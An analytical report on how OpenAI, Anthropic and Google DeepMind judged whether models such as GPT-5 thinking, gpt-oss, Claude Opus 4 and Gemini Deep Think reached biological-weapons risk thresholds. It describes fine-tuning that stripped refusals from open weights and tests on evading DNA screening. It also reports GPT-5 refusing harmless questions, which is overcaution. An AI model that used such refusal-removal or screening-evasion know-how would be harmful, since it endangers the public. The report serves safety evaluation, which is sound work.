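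SecureBio also set longer tasks, in which the ordinary GPT-5 thinking refused every prompt. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments, where o3 scored 1. It did better than o3 on a harder variant that also required evading screening (0.579 against o3's 0.493), slightly worse on laboratory automation (0.15 against 0.22, which was also the human score), and about the same on designing virology plasmids (0.825 against 0.830). SecureBio's staff then manually questioned the helpful-only models on hazardous topics and found them broadly similar in capability.

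### OpenAI's own tests, and the threshold that may have been passed

OpenAI's tests had similar results. o3 was still the best model on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT agent was still the best at finding errors in published protocols, though every model remained below the median expert at that task. OpenAI had replaced its virology test with a harder version in which a question can have several correct answers. The human score therefore fell from the 40 percent average OpenAI reported in July to a median of 22.1 percent, so the virology results in the two system cards are not comparable. *GPT-5s Are Alive* reviewed the same charts and found practically no change in biology.

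GPT-5 thinking came first on only one of these tests, TroubleshootingBench, which was also the newest. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that are not available online. They wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question includes a plausible mistake and the failed result, and the model has to identify and correct the mistake. After other experts reviewed the procedures, 52 remained. The test is meant to measure hands-on knowledge that a model can't look up by browsing, so it comes closer than most tests to measuring the laboratory skill that novices lack.

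Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicative threshold. GPT-5 thinking scored one percentage point more than o3. OpenAI reported this lead in the card's text but did not comment on the threshold. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from earlier the same month, o3 had the highest score of the models tested, and it was below 36.4 percent. If OpenAI used the same settings for both cards, GPT-5 thinking was at most about one point over the threshold and may have been under it.

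The test was too small for a one-point lead to matter much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced the test, reports that the human experts and the models answered only one question per procedure. With 52 questions, each is worth almost two points, so the lead is about half a question. The choice of questions alone makes a score near 36 percent uncertain by about 13 points either way. Even if OpenAI used all 156 questions for GPT-5 thinking, the uncertainty would be seven or eight points. The threshold is also uncertain, because the 80th percentile of twelve people depends on how one or two of them scored.

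The card has no new experiment with novices. To argue that users could not piece dangerous information together bit by bit, OpenAI cited a novice study that appears to be its earlier ChatGPT agent study, whose weaknesses are described above.

### Why GPT-5 thinking and not o3?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 without treating it as High. In August, it treated GPT-5 thinking as High, although the model performed about the same as o3 in testing. OpenAI's assessment of o3 had not changed. Wallace and colleagues still wrote in August that o3 "was determined to be below High capability", and they compared it with gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released that month.

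These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since OpenAI never found that GPT-5 thinking was High. But if the tests can show that o3 is below the threshold, a model with about the same results is probably below it too, and OpenAI could have said so. If they can't, it is unclear how OpenAI determined that o3 was below High.

The difference mattered in practice because o3 was still available when OpenAI wrote the GPT-5 card. Someone looking for dangerous help could use o3, which had about the same tested ability as GPT-5 thinking but weaker refusals and no High designation. On difficult prompts from testers with PhDs in fields relevant to biosafety, OpenAI found that o3 by itself responded safely 82.9 percent of the time and GPT-5 thinking 92.1 percent. Testers who compared the two models on bioweapons questions judged GPT-5 thinking safer in 60 percent of cases.

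OpenAI might defend the difference by saying that its standard had changed. It may have wanted something closer to proof in April and decided by the summer that a moderate chance of being High was enough. The "precautionary approach" in the introduction fits this explanation. But OpenAI did not write that its standard had changed, and it did not mention o3's rating when it explained the new one. If the standard did change, one would also expect OpenAI to reassess o3.

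The safeguards already built for ChatGPT agent are a better defence of the designation. Suppose safeguards prevent a loss *L* if a model really is High, prevent nothing if it is not, and impose a burden *C* either way. They are then worth applying when the chance that the model is High exceeds *C*/*L*. Let *L* be 100 units, and let *C* be 20 in April, when OpenAI would have had to delay a launch to finish them, and 5 in August. A model with a 10 percent chance of being High would fall below the 20 percent threshold in April but exceed the 5 percent threshold in August. OpenAI could therefore treat identical models differently in those two months without being inconsistent.

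The card supports the facts behind this defence. OpenAI wrote that many of the safeguards paralleled those for ChatGPT agent, and that it had reused the same monitoring models without testing them again. It did not give this as a reason for the designation, and doing so would have been uncomfortable because the framework defines High by what a model can do. If the rating also depends on how easy the safeguards have become to apply, outsiders can no longer read it as a measure of danger.

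*Expected updates* are the only defence that OpenAI itself gave as its main reason. Alone, they also fail to explain why OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as High but not o3, because when it released o3 it already expected its models to cross the threshold soon. By August, however, OpenAI had working safeguards to practise with. The most plausible explanation is therefore that OpenAI expected to need the safeguards soon and could now apply them with little extra burden.

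On a sample of realistic ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 thinking made far fewer factual errors than o3, a difference OpenAI did not mention in its biology section. The share of its factual claims that contained an error was 65 percent smaller than o3's, and it gave 78 percent fewer answers with a major error. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent had warned that wrong details could set a would-be attacker back by months. A novice can't spot such errors, so a more reliable model might help a novice more even if it scored the same on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI measured these error rates on general questions, and nobody has shown that they carry over to laboratory work. If they do, GPT-5 thinking was further ahead of o3 than the biology scores suggest, and the case for precaution was stronger than the one OpenAI made.

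### A reason that a test result cannot defeat

Suppose OpenAI had run the missing experiment, giving a helpful-only GPT-5 thinking to several hundred novices, and had found with little uncertainty that they did no better than novices with the tools of 2021. That result would remove the reason for the High designation if the reason was doubt about this model. It would hardly weaken the argument for using the designation to prepare for later models, because it is close to a premise of that argument that the current model is still short of High.

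The result could matter only if it showed that the model was far below the threshold, because OpenAI would then have less reason to expect the next update to cross it. A finding that the model was just below the threshold would change nothing.

To refute the readiness argument, a critic would have to show, for instance, that the coming updates will add little, or that OpenAI could have its safeguards working in time without running them on this model. Both objections depend on OpenAI's plans and staff, about which outsiders have almost no evidence. A critic disputing ChatGPT agent's designation, by contrast, can argue from test scores.

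OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking, like ChatGPT agent, to withhold detailed biological help that could be misused, and conceded that the model was more likely to refuse harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through. When OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, about a third of what it flagged was not dangerous. Until the planned version for vetted biologists arrived, a vaccine researcher in August 2025 could get a vague answer because of restrictions that OpenAI justified mainly by what a later version might be able to do.

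Those versions came quickly. In its December *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI again treated the new model, GPT-5.2, as High without definitive evidence. It described the model as still on the cusp, but this time did not mention readiness.

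## gpt-oss, August 2025: a model found to be below High

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after the company trained a copy of it to be as capable as possible in those areas.

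### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

When a model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can monitor its use, ban users and add protections later. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights and run the model themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could train away the model's refusals or train it directly for harm. Testing only the released version would not show what the model could do after such training.

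Wallace and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They first trained it until it almost never refused, and then trained one version, with web browsing, to do as well as possible in biology and another to do as well as possible in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement because they considered the model far from High in that area and doubted that a little more training would change that.

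They compared the strengthened biology model with a helpful-only version of o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their comparisons with the human scores OpenAI published.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile PhD (63%), not above the consensus (80%) |
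| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Higher than all three, by more than chance would explain | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| Long written answers on creating a threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three | Above the approximate expert score (20%) |
| SecureBio's four question sets, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing | Not given |

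In cybersecurity, the strengthened model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues wrote that a good score on these tests would not prove High capability, but that a poor one strongly indicates that a model lacks skills needed for it. o3 itself was also well short of the High threshold in cybersecurity. It was close to the threshold in biology, so the finding that the strengthened model was below High is much less secure there.

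### From o3 to a verdict on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues did not claim to settle the rating. They wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. Their comparison with o3 nevertheless suggests an argument for the biology verdict:

1. Even after OpenAI strengthened it, gpt-oss is no more capable than o3.
2. o3 is below High.
3. Outsiders will not get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.
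4. So gpt-oss is below High, even in the hands of a determined attacker.

If the first premise is strictly true, it does not matter how close o3 is to the High threshold. Suppose High begins at 60 on some scale of real capability and o3 stands at 59. A model no better than o3 is then below High. But if tests can show only that a model is "about the same" as o3, it might stand at 61. The lower scores on protocol errors and TroubleshootingBench therefore support the premise better than the similar average on SecureBio's questions does, and they also come from the tests closest to laboratory skill.

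OpenAI reported that SecureBio also set longer design tasks and questioned the models by hand, and found the strengthened gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth. The model also cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory, since a novice could not show it a photograph of a failed experiment. However, Wallace and colleagues cautioned that some of their error margins are several points wide, which makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is fairly good, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

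The second premise comes from OpenAI's April verdict on o3, which the study did not retest. If that verdict was wrong, the comparison shows only that gpt-oss is no more capable than a model that may itself be High. After April, OpenAI corrected o3's protocol-error score, and the new score put o3 below the median expert, which gives the verdict some support.

The third premise is a forecast about other people's efforts. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, which suggests that further specialized training had diminishing returns. Letting the model answer each question many times and choosing its most common answer did not help.

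Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data were small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. However, they found that o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the same reduction in biology data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests, so an attacker might gain little by putting the data back. Attackers also have more time than OpenAI had and will be able to apply training methods developed years later to the same weights, so OpenAI's result is an estimate of the worst case as of August 2025.

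If a reviewer is 95 percent confident of the first premise and 90 percent confident of each of the others, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 percent. The argument therefore guarantees only 75 percent confidence in its conclusion. The true figure may well be higher, because gpt-oss could be below High even if o3 were not. OpenAI did not publish a confidence level for any of the premises or for the verdict.

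### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the strengthened gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more cautious, writing that the release might add a small amount of new capability.

The design of the comparison supports that conclusion. The researchers strengthened gpt-oss but none of its competitors, so if a competitor matched it anyway, gpt-oss was probably not far ahead. It beat all three competitors only on TroubleshootingBench. Browsing helps little on that test, so the other models' lack of it probably does not explain much of the gap. An attacker who most needed help with laboratory problems might therefore have gained more from gpt-oss than the overall comparison suggests.

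Comparing a model with existing open models cannot show that it is below High, because the framework's baseline is the tools of 2021, which did not include DeepSeek R1. If several open models had already passed the threshold, a new one could equal them and still be High. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability even if no single release looked like a clear step up. OpenAI had used nearly the same reasoning three weeks earlier to justify treating ChatGPT agent as High.

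### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI showed its method to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI said it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

Some of these changes affected the evidence. OpenAI trained the strengthened model on more material about finding errors in protocols, added TroubleshootingBench, and updated its virology test. It also separated questions a model refused from those it got wrong, and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

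OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and use the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to calculate how well someone could do by using closed models and switching to open ones when the closed models refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models seldom refused these test questions, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

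The third was to stop using the protocol-error test to decide whether a model is High, because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. METR (2025) noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on this one. It was therefore the only one of the four whose result supported rating o3 below High, although o3 later also missed the expert score on TroubleshootingBench.

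METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It wrote that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of the 17, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. The difference may be an urgent request to state and justify clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, available safeguards "and more". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological capability, meaning thresholds fixed before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

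The published documents do not clarify the criteria. In the card, OpenAI calls 54 percent on the protocol-error test the experts' consensus score, whereas Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile of individual experts. All the models tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD score of 63 percent on tacit knowledge, yet OpenAI wrote that the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did not reach its indicative thresholds for High. Either the threshold on that test is above 63 percent or passing one test is not enough.

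METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The early results that METR saw came from a strengthened o4-mini, not gpt-oss. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the result. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study, but said that its conclusions did not change. The review therefore supports OpenAI's method of strengthening the model more than it supports the finding that the model was below High.

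### Why OpenAI ruled out High here but not for GPT-5 thinking

Lower scores partly explain why gpt-oss was found to be below High. It scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, whereas GPT-5 thinking roughly equaled o3. A reviewer could reasonably accept that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 but doubt the same claim about GPT-5 thinking.

OpenAI also published a stronger test of gpt-oss than of GPT-5 thinking. It trained gpt-oss to do as well as possible in biology and still found it mostly below o3, which makes the low result more convincing than ordinary testing could. For GPT-5 thinking, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version but did not report training it further in this way. It presumably could have, since it owned both the model and the method.

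The largest difference between the two cases was whether OpenAI could supply the safeguards that a High rating required. It treated GPT-5 thinking as High mainly to prepare for later updates, and it already had safeguards to apply. It had no obvious way to supply them for gpt-oss. Its study showed that further training can remove refusals, and once anyone could download the model, OpenAI could not monitor conversations on other people's computers or limit access to trusted users. A precautionary High designation would therefore probably have meant keeping the weights private, and OpenAI could release them under its framework only if it found that the model was below High.

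This gave OpenAI a reason to favor precaution for GPT-5 thinking and a finding of "below High" for gpt-oss. The two decisions can still be consistent. Precaution is justified when the chance that a model is High exceeds a threshold, which is the benefit that precaution sacrifices divided by the loss it would prevent. In the earlier example, the threshold for GPT-5 thinking was 5 percent. For gpt-oss, suppose that withholding the weights sacrifices 100 units of benefit, while a mistaken release causes harm that continues for years and totals 1,000 units. The threshold is then 10 percent, so a 7 percent chance of being High would justify precaution for GPT-5 thinking and release for gpt-oss. But if the benefit of open release were only 20 units, the threshold would fall to 2 percent, and the same 7 percent chance would mean that OpenAI should have kept the weights private. The decision depends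 on how much OpenAI valued an open release, and the company did not compare that value with the risk in the documents it published.

### A verdict that OpenAI cannot take back

If OpenAI had found in September 2025 that o3 was High, it could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model, which it has since taken out of production. It could not have done either for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. Because gpt-oss was compared with o3, an error in the o3 finding would also weaken the case for gpt-oss. A mistaken finding of "below High" is therefore more serious for an open-weight model, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence. OpenAI gathered stronger evidence for gpt-oss than for o3, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was strong enough without knowing OpenAI's criteria.

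When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content under a written policy, it determined that the earlier worst-case study of gpt-oss covered them too. It reasoned that they were further-trained versions of gpt-oss and that it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is plausible, but it makes the new models' rating depend on gpt-oss's rating, which in turn depends on o3's. The version of the study for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, again describes o3 as below High and the strengthened gpt-oss as weaker than o3.

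Wallace and colleagues did not expect this way of clearing open models to work indefinitely. They wrote that if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. Developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop others from training a released model for particular harmful tasks, and society would need better defenses against the threats.

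## Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025: how Anthropic and Google handled the same doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a model it had not shown to be dangerous, two months before OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, having released all its earlier models under the lighter ASL-2. Google DeepMind took a similar step with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Neither Anthropic nor Google knew whether its model had crossed the relevant threshold. Both had written rules for such cases, whereas OpenAI left them to its reviewers' judgment.

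### Anthropic's reason: it could not rule the danger out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High threshold is similar but covers only chemical and biological threats.

Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the new safeguards, that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for Opus 4 but "could not rule out the need" for it. The company wrote in the model's *System Card* (2025) that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and called the release under ASL-3 "a precautionary, provisional action."

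OpenAI's statement in July that it had "no definitive evidence" that its model met the definition of High is a weaker reason for safeguards, because the same would be true of a harmless model. OpenAI therefore needed a further argument, that small gains add up, to justify the designation. Anthropic's statement that it could not clearly rule out the danger is a reason for safeguards in itself, if the company is required to do so.

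Under Anthropic's policy, inconclusive tests were enough to require ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's announcement, explained that the higher standard applies if models reach the thresholds or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them."

In the same announcement, however, Anthropic presented the decision as a choice, writing that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution." It could describe the decision both ways because it had already decided to apply ASL-3 by the time it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became compulsory and to start improving them. OpenAI later made a similar readiness argument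 for GPT-5 thinking.

The rule mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2. Anthropic had to show that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold.

### The trial of weapons planning

Anthropic's main experiment tested whether its models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. Removing the safeguards avoided a flaw in OpenAI's later quizzes on abrin and anthrax, in which the model's refusals might have lowered novices' scores.

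| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had worked out that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 because it judged the model "sufficiently close" to the limit.

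That caution makes sense for such a small trial. If the ± figures are standard deviations among participants, the 95 percent interval for the Opus 4 ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95 percent margins on the averages, it is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial did not show that the true ratio was acceptable.

The trial also could not have shown that the model was dangerous by Anthropic's measure. It could only support clearing the model or leave its status in doubt. Because the control group averaged 25 percent, even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4, below the upper limit. Anthropic's alternative sign of significant risk was a raw gain of 0.8, presumably 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75.

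A score of 63 percent also does not mean that someone had a workable plan, because every participant made critical errors. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker indicator than real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed only Anthropic as having run such a trial. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the comparison in July, the same month OpenAI reported its own quizzes.

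### Two models, two verdicts

Anthropic ran other tests, most with thresholds set in advance. It published those thresholds with the results, whereas OpenAI would not share its internal thresholds with METR that summer. The virology tasks in the table cover long sequences of design and laboratory work, and their scores allow for five attempts.

| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
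|---|---|---|---|
| First virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | At least as good as experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory biology, four sets of questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
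| Evading DNA screening | One complete success | None | None |

Opus 4 passed the upper level on the first virology task and scored between the two levels on the second. It scored far below the level for weapons knowledge, where it did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic gave little weight to the virology questions because 3.7 Sonnet had also beaten the experts, and it considered the grading of the knowledge questions unreliable.

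Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Together, these results support Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the danger, but they don't show that the model had crossed the threshold.

The case for not applying ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 is weaker. The model scored above 50 percent on both virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic had said it needed further evaluation. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the level that would rule ASL-3 in. But staying under that level was not enough, because Anthropic's policy required it to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

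Anthropic had further evidence for its verdict on Sonnet 4. Deloitte found the model similar to 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4's ratio in the planning trial was only 1.70. But the trial used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. If the ± figures are 95 percent margins, the interval for the ratio also extends past 2.8, to about 3.0. The verdict may well be right, but Anthropic overstated the evidence when it wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach" its thresholds of concern.

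### What ASL-3 added, and what Anthropic did rule out

For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It also searched past conversations for misuse, paid people who reported universal jailbreaks, and allowed exemptions for vetted organizations. It adopted more than 100 new security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would take longer to copy them and be easier to catch. Anthropic did not claim these controls would stop the most capable state attackers.

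The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4. The relevant tests measured whether the model could help experts develop new kinds of weapons. Anthropic found that Opus 4 was far from that level, because it could not consistently complete computational biology tasks even with specialist tools, and experts thought it was unlikely to help them much.

On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the uncertainty. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that capability had not jumped, but did not rely on it to rule out ASL-4, because comparing each model with the previous one can miss a gradual crossing of the threshold. OpenAI made the same argument two months later for ChatGPT agent.

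Critics objected that Anthropic had decided ASL-4 protections were unnecessary without publishing the standard. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and criticises the May 2025 policy for not publicly defining it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its current policy, but it does not help outsiders check the claim that ASL-4 was unnecessary, because the test results are public and the standard is not.

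### Google's alert below the threshold

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a severe risk. A model reaches the first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties compared with what they could do without generative AI.

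Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level so that it has warning when a model may reach that level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyze the risk and draw up a response plan.

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that the model had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Whether it had reached the critical level needed "further study." Google gave the same reason as Anthropic for adding safeguards, writing that "we cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level.

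Google said it based its assessment mainly on the model's general capabilities and on an exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios. The experts estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages of an attack. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests that Google reported.

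However, the model did not consistently help with all the most difficult steps, and independent testers found errors in its answers that only an expert would notice. Google did not publish the experts' numerical estimates or the point at which it considered the alert threshold reached, so outsiders cannot repeat its judgment. They can do so at least roughly with Anthropic's trial.

Before launch, Google added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers. It also set up automated monitoring, with human review of suspicious use, and a way to disable abusive accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that these measures reduced the risk enough. Google did not need to strengthen the security of the model's weights, because it already met the level that its framework recommended for a model at the critical level. As with GPT-5 thinking,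 existing protections reduced the extra work that the precaution required.

Reaching an alert threshold did not always leave the rating uncertain. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for help with major cyberattacks, but Google concluded that the model was below the critical level because it still struggled with the hardest and most realistic challenges.

### Google returns to "not reached"

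Google settled the question of Deep Think within four months. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), but "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". This was a full reversal, because Google withdrew a precautionary rating from a named model. Google did not set out the analysis behind it.

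Google gave the newer Gemini 3 Pro an even lower rating than Deep Think, finding that it had not reached the alert threshold, which is below the critical level. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions, and showed no statistically significant change on a difficult virology test.

Google DeepMind (2025) changed what it was measuring when it published a third version of its framework in September. A model now reached the critical level if it helped actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." Including better-resourced actors makes the level easier to reach, but requiring such harm may make it harder. Google said the new version was better calibrated to real-world harm. Because the criteria changed, the two ratings do not show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think.

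Google had substantial evidence about Gemini 3 Pro itself. In scenarios that experts worked through, the model offered actors with low or medium resources little beyond what they could find on the web, and mostly saved them time. Outside testers found that it might save trained users time, but that it was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial in which novices used AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial comes closer than any written test to measuring what the thresholds describe.

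Although the rating had gone back to "not reached," Google kept its safeguards against these weapons in place for Gemini 3 Pro, again calling this a precaution. This weakens the objection that withdrawing a designation must expose the public to more risk, but it also means that a vaccine researcher inconvenienced by the safeguards gained little from the new rating.

### What each rule requires when tests are inconclusive

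The three companies' rules of mid-2025 lead to different obligations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in the safeguards | A determination that the model is High, or a choice to treat it as High | No determination that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | A response plan, once the model reaches the alert threshold |
| If the tests are inconclusive | Reviewers may ask for more research or recommend precaution | The company must apply the higher standard | The company must assess the risk and plan a response, usually including safeguards |
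| What remains to judgment | Whether to take precautions at all | What counts as "sufficiently far" | Where to set the alert and what the response should be |

In the earlier example, a model scored 58 on a test with a threshold of 60, too close to show whether its capability was above or below the threshold. OpenAI could treat the model as High but would not have to. Anthropic would have to apply the safeguards. If Google had set its alert at 50, it would have to investigate and plan a response, but it would not automatically have to apply safeguards.

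Now suppose that another model scores 52 percent on a larger test of 1,000 tasks, which puts its true rate between 49 and 55 percent. OpenAI could find it below High. Anthropic could rule out the danger if it considered a gap of at least five points sufficient. Google's alert would still go off, because the model's next version might cross the threshold. More precise testing can therefore satisfy Anthropic's rule while Google still has to act.

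Of the three, only Anthropic's rule made safeguards compulsory whenever the doubt remained. But Anthropic also decided for itself when the doubt was gone, and its decision on Sonnet 4 shows how much discretion that gave it. Google's rule required it to look more closely at a model near the threshold, but Google could change the level that triggered the alert. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April version, lists updating the alert threshold as one possible response to an alert, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is sensible when an alert has proved too sensitive, but it could also become a way to avoid acting on inconvenient results. Outsiders would have trouble telling which was the reason for a change when Google does not publish the threshold.

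By late 2025, Google had moved closer to Anthropic's approach. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a separate rating, "cannot rule out being at the CCL," for models whose status remains uncertain after Google DeepMind has considered the evidence and the limits of its tests. Google says it applies safeguards to such models accordingly.

The April 2026 framework also added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Google could therefore have to assess whether its safeguards are adequate even for a future Gemini model that falls short of the critical level.

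### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said that it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 and might return it to ASL-2. It soon turned its attention to ASL-4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an August 2025 addendum for the updated Opus 4.1, lists most of its biological tests under ruling out ASL-4, followed by "additional" ASL-3 tests. A later system card lists a virology trial and two rounds of expert probing for ASL-4. This shift is understandable because, once Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards running, proving that a model needed them would have changed little, whereas failing to rule out ASL-4 would have required it to add more.

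Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so the duty to rule out described above is the one in force in 2025. By September 2026, the company was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Treating a model as having reached CB-1 determines which safeguards it needs. This does not by itself mean that Anthropic has found the model can help someone make a known weapon, because Anthropic treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without any such finding. Anthropic applies no such precaution to CB-2 and instead judges that the model falls short of that threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic can therefore base its case for releasing Opus 5.5 on safeguards, even if the model is more capable than it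 appeared in tests. The case for novel weapons still depends on arguing that the model cannot help make them, and a test that missed this capability would undermine that argument.

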